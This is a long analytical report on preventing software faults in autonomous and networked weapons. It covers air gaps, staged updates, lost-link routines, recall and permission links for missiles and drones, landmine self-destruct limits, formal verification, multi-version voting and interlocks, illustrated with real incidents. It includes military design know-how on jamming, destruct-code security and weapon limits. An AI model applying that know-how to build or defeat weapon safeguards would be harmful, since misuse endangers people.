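Dividing a network into segments keeps a fault in one part from reaching the rest. After its shutdown, Browns Ferry disconnected the pump controllers and developed firewalls, filters that limit which devices can send to a controller and how much traffic gets through. On the Yorktown, a separate segment for the engines would have helped only if the engine controls had stopped reading their settings from the shared database. Otherwise, the zero would have passed through any firewall as ordinary data. A firewall would also have let through the message that released the drone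 boat's lock, because the message came from an authorised operator and was in the correct format.

Partitions apply the same idea inside a single computer. Modern aircraft often run several programs on one processor, and the operating system gives each its own area of memory and its own slice of time. In every tenth of a second, flight control might have 40 milliseconds, navigation 30 and the radio 30. If the radio program gets stuck in an endless loop, it wastes only its own 30 milliseconds, and flight control keeps running. If it tries to write outside its own memory, the hardware blocks the write.

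Part of Falcon ran without such isolation in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where it could monitor everything else on the computer. The error therefore crashed the whole machine, whereas in an ordinary program it would probably have crashed only that program.

### Fifty weapons instead of a thousand

Releasing an update in stages limits how many units a fault can reach before someone notices it. Since its outage, CrowdStrike has released new detection rules to successively larger groups of computers, and staff study the results before each step.

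Suppose an armed force has 1,000 autonomous drones, each carrying four missiles, and a software update contains a defect that makes a drone attack wrong targets as soon as it is airborne. If every drone receives the update overnight and flies the next morning, the fleet could make 4,000 wrong attacks. If only 50 drones receive it, they could make at most 200, and the other 950 would still have the old software. Flying the 50 without live missiles at first would reduce the number to zero but slow the release.

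This works well because the defect appears immediately. For rarer defects, the benefit depends on how long the 50 drones fly before the others get the update. The next table assumes that each drone flies ten hours a day and that failures occur independently at a constant rate. Together, the 50 drones fly 3,500 hours in one week and 14,000 hours in four.

| Average flying time per failure | Chance that 50 drones reveal the defect in one week | In four weeks | Failures if all 1,000 drones have it |
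|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | Over 99.9 percent | Over 99.9 percent | 100 a day |
| 1,000 hours | 97 percent | Over 99.9 percent | 10 a day |
| 10,000 hours | 30 percent | 75 percent | 1 a day |
| 100,000 hours | 3 percent | 13 percent | 1 every ten days |

Delaying an update for a week catches nearly all the defects that would cause chaos across the fleet. It usually misses a defect that causes one failure every 10,000 hours, which would still produce a wrong attack somewhere every day. Waiting four weeks catches three-quarters of such defects. The longer wait also delays useful corrections, so an armed force has to decide how urgent each update is.

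The table doesn't apply to a defect triggered only by a particular date, place or enemy tactic. The 50 drones will reveal such a defect only if they meet the trigger during the trial. Flying fifty F-22s over Nevada for a month would not have revealed their problem at the date line. AT&T's faulty update ran for about a month in all 114 switches before the combination of events that triggered the failure occurred, so it would probably have passed a month's trial in a few switches. Choosing the 50 drones from different bases, climates and missions improves the odds of finding such a defect, because the group then meets more of the conditions that the whole fleet will meet.

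The method also requires old and new versions to work together during the trial. Knight Capital's losses began on a server that still had old code after the other seven had been updated. The Air Force could not limit the new messages in the GPS upgrade to 50 receivers, because satellites broadcast to everyone. The equivalent precaution there is to test every type of receiver before the change, which the Air Force had not done.

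### The same defect on both sides of the gap

Isolation prevents one machine's failure from causing another's, but isolated machines can still fail for the same reason. Suppose an army had 50 Patriot batteries in 1991, none connected to any other, and switched them all on when a war began. With the software used at Dhahran, all 50 would have started losing track of Scuds about 20 hours later, because each had the same clock error from the start.

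A fleet of air-gapped weapons with identical software can still suffer a common-mode failure. Isolation protects each weapon from the others' messages, but the same date, weather or enemy decoys can trigger the same software fault in all of them.

The A400M that crashed near Seville lost its engine data when workers installed software on the ground. Weapons without a network connection also receive new programs, maps and mission plans from portable drives or maintenance laptops, and each of these is a temporary link. A technician who copies the same faulty file to 1,000 isolated weapons spreads the defect as widely as a network would, only more slowly. Loading each weapon by hand might take weeks, so people could stop installing the file if the first few weapons failed. Slow installation therefore works as an unplanned staged rollout, provided that somebody uses the early weapons and reports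 what happens.

### Do air gaps hold?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from malicious software, because investigators look for the traces it leaves. That evidence is relevant to accidents, since a faulty file can cross an air gap by the same route as a malicious one.

In 2003 an untargeted internet worm called Slammer reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's data line that bypassed the plant's firewall. It disabled a safety display for nearly five hours, though the reactor was already out of service. In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop in the Middle East, and the program on it spread to classified networks that had no connection to the internet. In 2011 a virus infected computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews remotely flew armed drones. The crews used portable drives to load maps and move videos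 between machines, and Wired reported that technicians suspected these drives had carried the virus. The Air Force said the virus had not affected flight control.

Sean McGurk, who ran a US government centre that advised industry on computer security, told Congress in 2011 that in hundreds of inspections of private companies, the centre's staff had never found a control network that was truly separate from the company's office network. He estimated that there were 11 direct connections between the two on average, and as many as 250 in extreme cases. Those companies were not a random sample, and the figures are old. Armed forces guard their classified networks more strictly than a water company guards the controls for its pumps, and they don't publish such counts for weapons. Still, the owners in McGurk's inspections often believed their networks were separate when they weren't. That belief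 is a hazard because it gives people a reason to skip the checks that would catch an incoming fault.

The evidence supports treating an air gap as a strong barrier that people routinely open. While the gap is in place, it stops floods of traffic and unwanted messages almost completely. It protects much less against bad files, because the weapon's normal maintenance includes loading files from outside.

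### More connections in 2025 and 2026

Overall, armed forces are adding connections. The Pentagon's planned joint command network would link sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, backed by more than £1 billion, so that one service's weapon can strike a target found by another service's sensor. According to Dawn's story, the US Navy wants autonomous boats that move in swarms. The boats in a swarm have to exchange messages to stay together.

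Many of these connections run through a few shared services. On 24 July 2025, a failure in the internal software of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, interrupted service worldwide for about two and a half hours, including for Ukrainian units along the front. The units had separate terminals, but every terminal relied on the same core software.

Jamming has led both sides in Ukraine to fit drones with software that can finish an attack after the radio link fails, and to fly others on long optical fibres that radio jamming can't reach. These drones have fewer radio links in combat, but they still receive their software on the ground, often in frequent updates as each side adapts to the other's jamming. A shared update can therefore put the same defect in thousands of drones, and the defect can then appear in flight when no radio link remains to stop them.

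## When does cutting a weapon's connections make an accident worse?

A link that lets a fault into a weapon also lets people monitor the weapon, stop it and correct its software. Cutting the link keeps some faults out, but it makes the faults already inside harder to deal with. People can't recall the weapon after launch, and they have to go to it to repair it. The weapon and its crew also lose other units' information about who is friendly.

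Whether isolation makes accidents more common depends on where the faults come from and how often people can stop them. Suppose that in 10,000 missions a drone has one dangerous fault that arrives over its network and ten that come from defects in its own software. With the link, it has 11 faults, but if operators stop nine in ten of them before they hurt anyone, it has about one accident. Without the link, it has ten accidents, because operators can't stop any of the ten software faults.

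If *n* faults arrive over the network and *d* come from inside, isolation causes more accidents than keeping the link whenever operators can stop more than *n*/(*n* + *d*) of all failures. In this example, that threshold is only one in 11. With ten faults from the network and one from inside, operators would have to stop more than ten in 11 for keeping the link to cause fewer accidents.

This rule leaves out the size of the accidents. A fault that arrives over a network may reach a thousand drones at once, so an armed force might accept several small accidents to avoid one large one.

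### A helicopter drone near Washington

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, at Patuxent River in Maryland. About 75 minutes after take-off the operators lost contact, according to FlightGlobal's *AUVSI* (2010). Losing the radio connection, known as lost link, is routine for drones, and the Fire Scout's program should have brought it back to base. Instead it flew about 23 miles north-northwest, into the restricted airspace around Washington.

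The Navy blamed a "software anomaly". According to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), the helicopter apparently dropped its lost-link routine and continued on its course because a command reached it just as it was about to start the routine.

Programmers call this defect a race condition because the outcome depends on the exact timing of two events. Tests can easily miss it. Suppose the routine takes half a second to start and operators send a command once a minute on average. Only about one lost link in 120 would trigger the fault, and a team that tested the routine 50 times would have a 66 percent chance of never seeing it. The Navy's Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006.

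The incident ended when the operators regained the link by switching to another ground control station and landed the helicopter safely. That took 20 minutes according to AFP's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010), and half an hour according to Security Magazine's *When Drones Go Crazy!* (2010). The Navy said the helicopter stayed at least 40 miles from the capital. Admiral Sandy Winnefeld, who was responsible for US air defence, told reporters that commanders had considered whether to shoot it down or let it run out of fuel.

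A Fire Scout with no radio receiver could not have received the badly timed command. But if some other defect had sent it off course, the only options would have been Winnefeld's two. The Register describes an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan that also failed to follow its safety routine. Its operators could not regain control, and a US fighter shot it down before it could cross the border.

Lost-link routines take over when nobody can correct them, so they need to work the first time. Fern notes in a NASA paper that these routines differ widely between aircraft, that no standard governed them in US civil airspace, and that drones do not always follow them as their crews expect.

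### Slow repairs

At Dhahran in 1991, the corrected Patriot software arrived a day after the Scud struck. Isolating weapons from networks can make such delays much longer. Suppose 1,000 weapons share a dangerous defect and a correction is ready. A network could deliver it to all of them within a day. If technicians have to load it by hand and can reach 20 weapons a day, the last weapon waits 50 days and the average one about 25. If the defect causes one wrong attack for every 5,000 days a weapon is in service, the isolated fleet would make about five wrong attacks before every weapon was corrected, while the connected fleet would probably make none.

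A warning needs only a telephone and can reach the crews before the correction does. Commanders could order everyone to stop using the weapon until technicians have repaired it. But this doesn't help with weapons already in flight, and taking an air defence system out of service for 50 days may lead to more deaths than the defect would.

Repairs also depend on somebody noticing the failure. After the Fire Scout came back, the Navy grounded all six of its Fire Scouts and developed a software change within weeks. A weapon that sends nothing back and destroys itself when it attacks leaves its makers much less evidence. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, points out that when drones operate under jamming, nobody can verify what they saw or hit, even afterwards. A defect could cause attacks on the wrong targets for months while the developers count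 them as successes.

### The Gettysburg's missing information

In December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US fighter while protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea from missiles and drones launched by the Houthi movement in Yemen. The fighter was returning to land on the carrier, as was a second jet that the cruiser's next missile narrowly missed.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) and Link 16 should both have shown that the jets were friendly. Link 16 is a radio network on which ships and aircraft share what they detect and report their own positions. The article *Five minutes of chaos* reports that both systems had been failing for weeks. Link 16 went down for about three hours on the evening of the shootdown, but the outage ended more than two hours before the ship fired, so it can't have been the direct cause.

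But some of the data was still missing. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy investigators, who listed the faulty IFF and a problem with the aircraft's position reports on Link 16 among the ship's deficiencies. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage that night so that its helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead had a radar fault. The crew thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and labelled the two jets "unknown".

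The sailors on watch did not know that IFF wasn't working, so the lack of a reply was misleading. Suppose that 95 of 100 approaching aircraft are friendly and five are hostile, and that working IFF gets a reply from 99 percent of friendly aircraft and no hostile ones. About six aircraft stay silent and five of those are hostile, so a silent aircraft has an 84 percent chance of being hostile. If IFF is broken, all 100 aircraft stay silent and the chance is only 5 percent. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will judge a silent aircraft as if IFF were working.

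Missing data was only part of the explanation. The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, a crew that did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough, and poor cohesion among the ships. It does not mention the data links. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and took no part in planning that day's air strikes. The investigators concluded that the captain had enough information overall to know that firing was wrong. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that they also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

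The broken links left the jets unidentified, but nobody had to fire. The broken links were especially dangerous because the crew still trusted them. A display could reduce that danger by regularly checking IFF against an aircraft already known to be friendly and showing a warning if it gets no reply. But crews aren't always cautious when they know a link is missing. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 fired without a data link to headquarters.

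A connection gives people a chance to stop an accident, but they still have to use it. In this case, one of the first signs of the mistake was a call of "Stop shooting at us" over a voice link. The order to stop was still slow to come, and other calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

The IFF problem also affected other types of ship. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the service had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in the Aegis combat system.

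### Drones without an antenna

Jamming gives designers a reason to build weapons that need no link to an operator. A jammer drowns out the operator's signal with a stronger one. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so if the operator is 20 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is one kilometre away, the jammer's signal is 400 times stronger at the drone. The link is therefore weakest near the target, where the operator most needs it.

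When an unarmed drone loses its link, turning back is usually the safe choice. If attack drones do the same, an enemy can send them all home with a cheap jammer, so designers prefer drones that can finish the attack alone. Once a drone can do that, an antenna adds weight and cost for little military benefit. Removing the pilot also appeals in Ukraine because drone pilots have become prime targets there.

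On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that Ukrainian investigators concluded from the wreckage that people had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station. The drone would then choose its exact target nearby by itself, most likely propane tanks, which its software had been trained to recognise. It hit a wall first and exploded.

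The drone belonged to a group of about six that sent no radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Investigators found a small Nvidia computer holding pictures of the terrain, which the drone could match to its camera's view to stay on course, but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, though Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs of two other drones. Ukraine says Russia has tested such drones in the city since May. Ukraine has tested its own in Crimea.

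The attack shows that nobody could have called the drone off after launch. If someone had entered the coordinates of the wrong building, the people who launched it could have discovered the mistake a minute later and been unable to stop it. Because the attack was deliberate, it isn't evidence of how often such weapons fail by accident.

A drone could carry a receiver but no transmitter, so that it would not reveal its position by sending signals. How useful the receiver is would depend on what the drone does when no message arrives.

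| Type of link | If jamming or a fault blocks the signal | If someone forges the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Abort link: the weapon attacks unless it receives an order to stop | It attacks | It stops |
| Permission link: the weapon attacks only while it keeps receiving approval | It stops | It attacks |

An abort link suits armed forces that worry most about a weapon failing to attack, while a permission link is better for those more concerned about a mistaken attack. Nuclear missiles have neither kind of link once they are in flight.

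### Why nobody can recall a nuclear missile

Missiles on test flights usually carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio. SpaceWar reported that the US Air Force ended the flight of an unarmed Minuteman III on 1 November 2023 after an anomaly. The same type of missile has no receiver for this radio command when it carries a nuclear warhead.

Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, trace military opposition to disabling missiles in flight to the early Cold War, drawing on a history by the journalist Eric Schlosser. Strategic Air Command refused to put self-destruct devices on operational missiles because the Soviet Union might find a way to blow up all the missiles in flight. General Thomas Power, one of its commanders, warned that people with inside knowledge could use any recall mechanism to "dud" the weapon.

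The physicist Sherman Frankel challenged this policy in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990). He pointed to a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which requires a country that launches a nuclear weapon by accident to make every effort to destroy it or render it harmless. The US government had never built a way to do this for a missile in flight, and Frankel could find no official study of the idea.

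Frankel's proposed system would work in four steps:

- Sensors near the silos and on satellites report the launch to a control centre.
- The officials who have the authority to order a launch decide whether to abort it.
- A satellite relays a coded destruct signal to the missile. A 12-watt transmitter in high orbit would be strong enough.
- The warhead destroys itself in space, and the government tells the target country where and when to look.

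The code would be a random string of 32 ones and zeros, which allows about 4.3 billion combinations. If a missile's receiver accepted 100 attempts and then shut, an enemy guessing at random would have a 1 in 43 million chance of destroying it. Even with 100 guesses at each of 400 missiles, the chance of destroying any of them would be less than 1 in 100,000.

Stealing the codes is a more realistic threat than guessing them. Frankel suggested splitting each code between several sites, so that a spy would need access to more than one. He also proposed a "disable code" that would permanently switch off a missile's destruct receiver. Once a government had irrevocably decided to fight, it could send this code and remove the enemy's chance to interfere. The recall link would then protect against mistakes in peacetime and during a crisis, without weakening the missiles in a war.

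The main benefit of a recall link is extra time to assess a warning. Frankel calculated that a president would gain about 20 minutes, because officials could keep checking while the missiles were in flight. In November 1979, officers dismissed NORAD's false alarm in less than six minutes. If a president had launched missiles at the start of that alarm, there would have been plenty of time to destroy them using a recall link.

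But a president who can recall a missile may be more willing to launch one. Frankel mentions the worry that leaders might "play chicken" with their missiles, but considers it unrealistic. If recall works nine times in ten, leaders would have to launch on false alarms more than ten times as often before the link increased the number of missiles that reach their targets by mistake.

That calculation leaves out the other side's reaction. The target country would see the missiles on radar and might fire back before they destroyed themselves. Frankel therefore rejected relying on silent disarming alone, since nobody on the ground could confirm it. Even an ordinary explosion might be a trick. The most convincing proof would be a very small nuclear explosion in space, which satellites could detect by its X-rays.

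Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they disliked the idea of a destruct link because it would make the weapons more complex and less reliable. Such a link can also cause accidents. HeliHub (2011) reported that the Pentagon's chief weapons tester had found that a tap of the space bar could start the Fire Scout's self-destruct sequence.

Allen and Levin, a retired Marine general and a technology executive, argue that modern encryption has resolved the old concern about interference. They want the United States to include a one-way abort link in Sentinel, the missile that will replace the Minuteman III. The link would work for most of the half-hour flight but not during re-entry, when hot gas around the warhead blocks radio signals. Their confidence in the encryption is reasonable, but the mathematics behind it is rarely the weakest part of a system. Borja (2020) cites an official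 study of US weapon systems, including nuclear ones, that found basic faults such as poor password management and unencrypted communications.

The case for a recall link is strongest for a single missile launched by accident or without authority. Its owner could destroy it and phone the target country, and neither side would have much reason to doubt the other. Cole (2001) reported that former senator Sam Nunn proposed self-destruct devices for such launches in 2001, as a cheaper and more effective protection than missile defence. The link would help less after a launch of several hundred missiles, because the other government would have to trust a promise that they were all about to explode harmlessly.

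### Limits that need no link

Unlike in the missile example, cutting a permission link limits the harm, because the weapon needs repeated approval to keep attacking. Suppose an armed drone may attack only for ten minutes after it last received approval, and its operators send approval every minute. If the drone starts attacking a wrong target every five minutes, the operators can stop sending approval, and it will make at most two more attacks. This works even if the drone's radio has failed.

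Occasional interference would rarely stop such a drone. If half the messages fail at random, the chance that ten in a row fail is about 1 in 1,000. If 90 percent fail, that chance rises to 35 percent, and a jammer that blocks every message will disarm the drone in ten minutes. The method is therefore more practical for drones on patrol during a crisis than for an attack deep in enemy territory. Commanders could use Frankel's disable code to switch off the need for permission once a war has begun.

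A person also has to decide whether to renew approval each time, or at least watch the drone closely enough to withhold it. If a computer on the ground sends approval automatically, a fault in that computer could keep a failing drone armed for hours.

Designers can also restrict a weapon's operating time, area and ammunition before launch, and these limits work without messages. For example, a drone that carries 20 missiles and attacks a wrong target every five minutes in a three-hour flight can fire no more than those 20 missiles.

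| Limit | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|
| None beyond the 20 missiles | 20 |
| Weapons lock after 30 minutes | 6 |
| Only four missiles on board | 4 |
| An area with only two objects it could mistake for targets | 2 |

The ammunition limit is the only one that works whatever the software does. A time limit requires a working clock, and an area limit requires correct navigation, which the F-22s lost at the international date line. If the same program chooses the targets and enforces the limits, one defect could disable both. A separate timer that cuts power to the launcher would be safer, though engineers would still have to set it correctly.

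Each limit also makes the weapon less useful. A drone that locks its weapons after 30 minutes can't wait all afternoon for a hidden missile launcher to appear, and an enemy who knows about the limit can stay under cover until the 30 minutes are up.

Armed drones also need a safe routine for when they lose their control link. The drone should probably lock its weapons first, because every other choice has a drawback. Circling gives the link time to return but uses fuel. Flying home may take the drone past friendly air defences whose crews don't expect it. Landing where it is leaves live weapons on the ground, possibly near civilians.

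### Ten thousand landmines

Landmines are among the oldest weapons that attack without a communications link or a person's approval, and governments have already agreed on numerical limits for some of them. The United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996) requires two mechanisms in each anti-personnel mine that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. The first is self-destruction, which blows the mine up automatically. At most 10 percent of mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. The second is self-deactivation, which makes the mine harmless when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. With both mechanisms, at most one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

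| Time after laying 10,000 mines | Most that may remain live |
|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 |
| 30 days | 1,000 |
| 120 days | 10 |

If self-destruction leaves 1,000 mines, the backup has to stop all but ten of them, so it can fail at most 1 percent of the time. The combined failure rate is then 10 percent of 1 percent, or one in 1,000.

This multiplication is correct only if the two mechanisms fail for separate reasons. Suppose a manufacturing flaw disables both in one mine out of 200. That adds 50 live mines to the expected ten, bringing the total to six times the limit. If a single program controlled both mechanisms, one defect could leave all 10,000 live. A battery is a good backup because it doesn't depend on the program. If the battery runs flat early, the mine may fail to destroy itself, but it also loses the power it needs to detonate.

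The protocol sets a design standard, so its numbers are not evidence of how real mines perform. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 mines stay live after 120 days, a manufacturer would have to leave about 3,000 mines for that long and find none still live.

Governments could write a similar rule for autonomous drones, with limits in hours instead of days. A drone might lock its weapons after two hours and carry a battery that can't power them for more than four. A drone that has fallen to the ground would still need these limits, because its warhead may be live. In Zaporizhzhia, some of the Russian drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact.

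The protocol also allows people to take the place of these mechanisms. Armed forces may lay anti-personnel mines by hand without the mechanisms if they fence and mark the area, monitor it, and clear the mines before leaving. Some mines that throw fragments in one direction need neither mechanism nor fence for up to 72 hours if the unit that placed them stays nearby and keeps civilians away. The protocol took effect in December 1998, and the United Nations lists 107 parties to it.

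The same choice between supervision and built-in limits applies to autonomous weapons. The next table compares a connected weapon, an isolated one, and an isolated one with limits on its operating time, area and ammunition. Connected weapons can have these limits too, in case operators notice a failure too late.

| Fault | Connected | Isolated | Isolated, with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update | Can reach the whole fleet in minutes | Spreads only as fast as technicians load it | Spreads just as slowly, and each weapon can do less harm |
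| A mistaken command by radio | Can start or unlock the weapon | Cannot arrive | Cannot arrive |
| A built-in defect that selects wrong targets | Operators can stop the weapon if they notice in time | The weapon continues until it runs out of ammunition, targets or fuel | The weapon stops at the first limit it reaches |
| A friendly aircraft that looks hostile | Other units can correct the error, unless they share it | Nobody can correct it | Nobody can correct it, but fewer aircraft are within reach |
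| A known defect awaiting repair | Correction takes hours or days | Correction may take weeks | Correction may take weeks, with less harm in the meantime |
| Jamming or a broken radio | The lost-link routine takes over, and may have defects of its own | No effect on control | No effect on control |
| A defect in the limits themselves | Operators can still step in | There are no added limits to fail | Only physical limits, such as ammunition and battery life, still hold |

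## Can software be built so that errors do not reach the weapon?

Limits on ammunition and operating time reduce harm only after the software has failed. Engineers can also try to stop an error before it becomes a command to fire. They can prove parts of the program correct, have several teams each write a version and compare the results, put a simpler device between the program and the launcher, or, before anyone writes the code, work out how a dangerous command could arise.

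### Proving a few lines of firing logic

Tests cover only the cases that testers choose. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program meets its specification for every possible input.

Take the earlier example of a drone that may fire only within ten minutes of an operator's approval. Its clock counts whole seconds, and it keeps the time of the last approval in permanent memory. The program contains these lines:

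```
age = now - approved
if age <= 600:
    fire()
```

An engineer writes the requirement as a formula: whenever the program reaches the fire command, *now* − *approved* must be between 0 and 600. A proof tool then tries to derive this formula from the code. The proof fails here, and many tools would report a counterexample, such as *now* = 0 and *approved* = 50,000. The approval's age is then −50,000, which is less than 600, so the drone fires. This can happen if the drone restarts and its clock resets to zero, as the Patriot's did.

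The engineer changes the condition to "0 <= age <= 600", and the proof now succeeds. The program reaches the fire command only if *age* is between 0 and 600, and *age* equals *now* − *approved*, so the formula holds. The proof covers every pair of values for *now* and *approved*. If each can take two billion values (2^31), testing all the pairs at a billion per second would take 146 years.

But the drone still isn't safe. About 14 hours after the restart, its clock reaches 50,000 again, and for the next ten minutes the program accepts the old approval as new. The proof is valid, but the formula contains only clock readings, and the engineer assumed the clock never goes backwards. Someone has to notice that assumption and require the drone to erase old approvals when it restarts.

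### A kernel that took 20 person-years

The best-known proof of a practical program is for seL4, a small operating system kernel developed in Australia. A kernel has full control of the computer, so a single bug in it can cause any amount of damage, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) point out in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. They wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do, then a more detailed one, then about 10,000 lines of C code. They proved that the code does only what the specifications allow. Later proofs showed that the compiled machine instructions match the C code, and that the kernel can stop programs in separate partitions from interfering with each other.

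By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, or 48 for each line of code. The researchers still had to assume that the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written assembly code were correct.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that designing and writing the kernel took two person-years. Verification took another 20, of which 11 went to the proof and nine to proof methods and tools. Even with the tools ready, proving a program of 20 million lines at the same rate would take about 22,000 person-years. Engineers therefore had to limit proofs to a few small, critical parts.

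### Hackers aboard a helicopter

In 2012 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which tested this selective approach on real vehicles. HACMS was meant to keep hackers out, but a barrier that confines a hacker to one part of a computer also confines a program that crashes by itself.

Professional hackers had six weeks to attack the vehicles, with full access to the source code, before each round of improvements was accepted as a success. In the first round, before any improvements, they took over a small quadcopter in flight and made it ignore its operator. Engineers then rebuilt its software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved, among other things, that the quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and the hackers could not break in again.

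For the next trial, engineers installed seL4 on the quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. One partition held the verified code, including the code for talking to the ground station. The other ran Linux and, on the quadcopter, an unverified camera program. This time the hackers started with complete control of the Linux partition. They wrecked the camera program while the quadcopter was flying, but the flight controls kept working. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

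This is strong evidence that partitions can work on a real aircraft, but weaker evidence about accidents in general, because the programme assumed that the hardware was correct and its proofs did not address whether a weapon would choose the right target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* describes later plans to try such software on the Reaper, an armed drone.

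### Proofs written by AI

AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's AI model, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs. The work took a few weeks, and the proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026).

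Nobody has to read all those lines, because a small program called the proof checker rejects any proof with an invalid step. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that an AI model can produce nonsense without doing harm, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

The project began with fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 such tests that the program would finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude also found and patched bugs. The proofs apply to programs that do one task at a time, on a mathematical model of one type of chip and of Linux.

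Most of these proofs don't show that a library gives the right answer. In one case, though, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows its published standard, according to OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site.

Trying to prove that the software could not crash would have exposed the CrowdStrike defect, in which the program read a 21st value from a list of 20. It would not have caught the Patriot's clock error, because mixing two time conversions never crashed the program. It could also miss the defect on the invented ship, where the program puts the 257th object's data in another object's place. That place is still inside the table, so the program breaks no memory rule. To prove that the ship keeps 500 objects apart, someone must first write down that requirement.

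As proofs become easier to produce, writing requirements becomes the hard part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make this point about AI-written proofs in general in *The proof is in the spec*. The drone's clock shows why they are right, although their company sells verification services.

### Bugs in verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for errors that remain after software is formally verified. They spent more than eight months examining three verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers, and found 16 bugs.

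Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. One server, for example, crashed when a single read from the network returned only part of a request. Three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of those could make the tools accept an incorrect program. The other two bugs were in the specifications.

The researchers searched specifically for bugs in the part that the proofs covered and found none. Mature systems of the same kind without proofs had many. The sample is small and the systems were research prototypes, but the result still favours proof. Engineers can also use it to decide where to concentrate their tests, since the faulty layers usually had only a few hundred lines. On the drone, the equivalent layer is the code that passes the clock reading and the operator's approval to the firing program.

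### Letting several programs vote

Separate teams can each write a version of the same program, so that the other versions outvote a faulty one. This idea dates from 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). It works well only if the teams make different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers working independently wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and each version went through a million tests. The individual versions were very reliable, but Knight and Leveson found that two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have by chance, so the assumption was false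 for this problem.

Supporters of the method criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. The experiment covered one problem, and the programmers were students. Professional teams might share fewer mistakes, but they would probably still share some, because some inputs are hard for everybody.

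Even a few shared mistakes remove most of the benefit of using several programs. Suppose each program decides to fire in 1,000 of every million situations where it should not. The next table compares fully independent errors with a case where a tenth of each program's errors occur in situations where all the programs err.

| Rule | Wrong decisions to fire per million, independent errors | Wrong decisions to fire per million, a tenth shared |
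|---|---|---|
| One program decides | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two of three must agree | 3 | 102 |
| All three must agree | 0.001 | 100 |

In the last column, voting makes wrong attacks about ten times rarer, but it would make them over 300 times rarer if the programs' errors were independent. Requiring all three programs to agree prevents almost no further wrong attacks, because the programs share nearly all the remaining errors. If each program is as likely to miss a real threat as to see a false one, that rule would also make the weapon fail to fire at almost 3,000 of every million real threats.

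Armed forces could give different programs to different weapons, but a mistake in the specification that the programs share would still affect the whole fleet.

AI has made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and Shape of Code describes new experiments with them. But 27 versions from one AI model may have similar flaws, so engineers would have to measure how often they fail together.

### Blocking a dangerous action from outside

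Designers who use containment assume that the main program will sometimes be wrong. The simplest form of containment is a hardware interlock, such as a switch on an aircraft's landing gear that cuts power to the weapons while the wheels carry the aircraft's weight, regardless of what the software commands.

Some of the best evidence for interlocks comes from medicine. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, relied on software for safety checks that the older Therac-20 also made with independent circuits. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, reported in 1993 that the Therac-20 had one of the same software defects. On that machine, the interlock circuits protected patients by shutting off the beam, but they also hid the defect because staff noticed only blown fuses.

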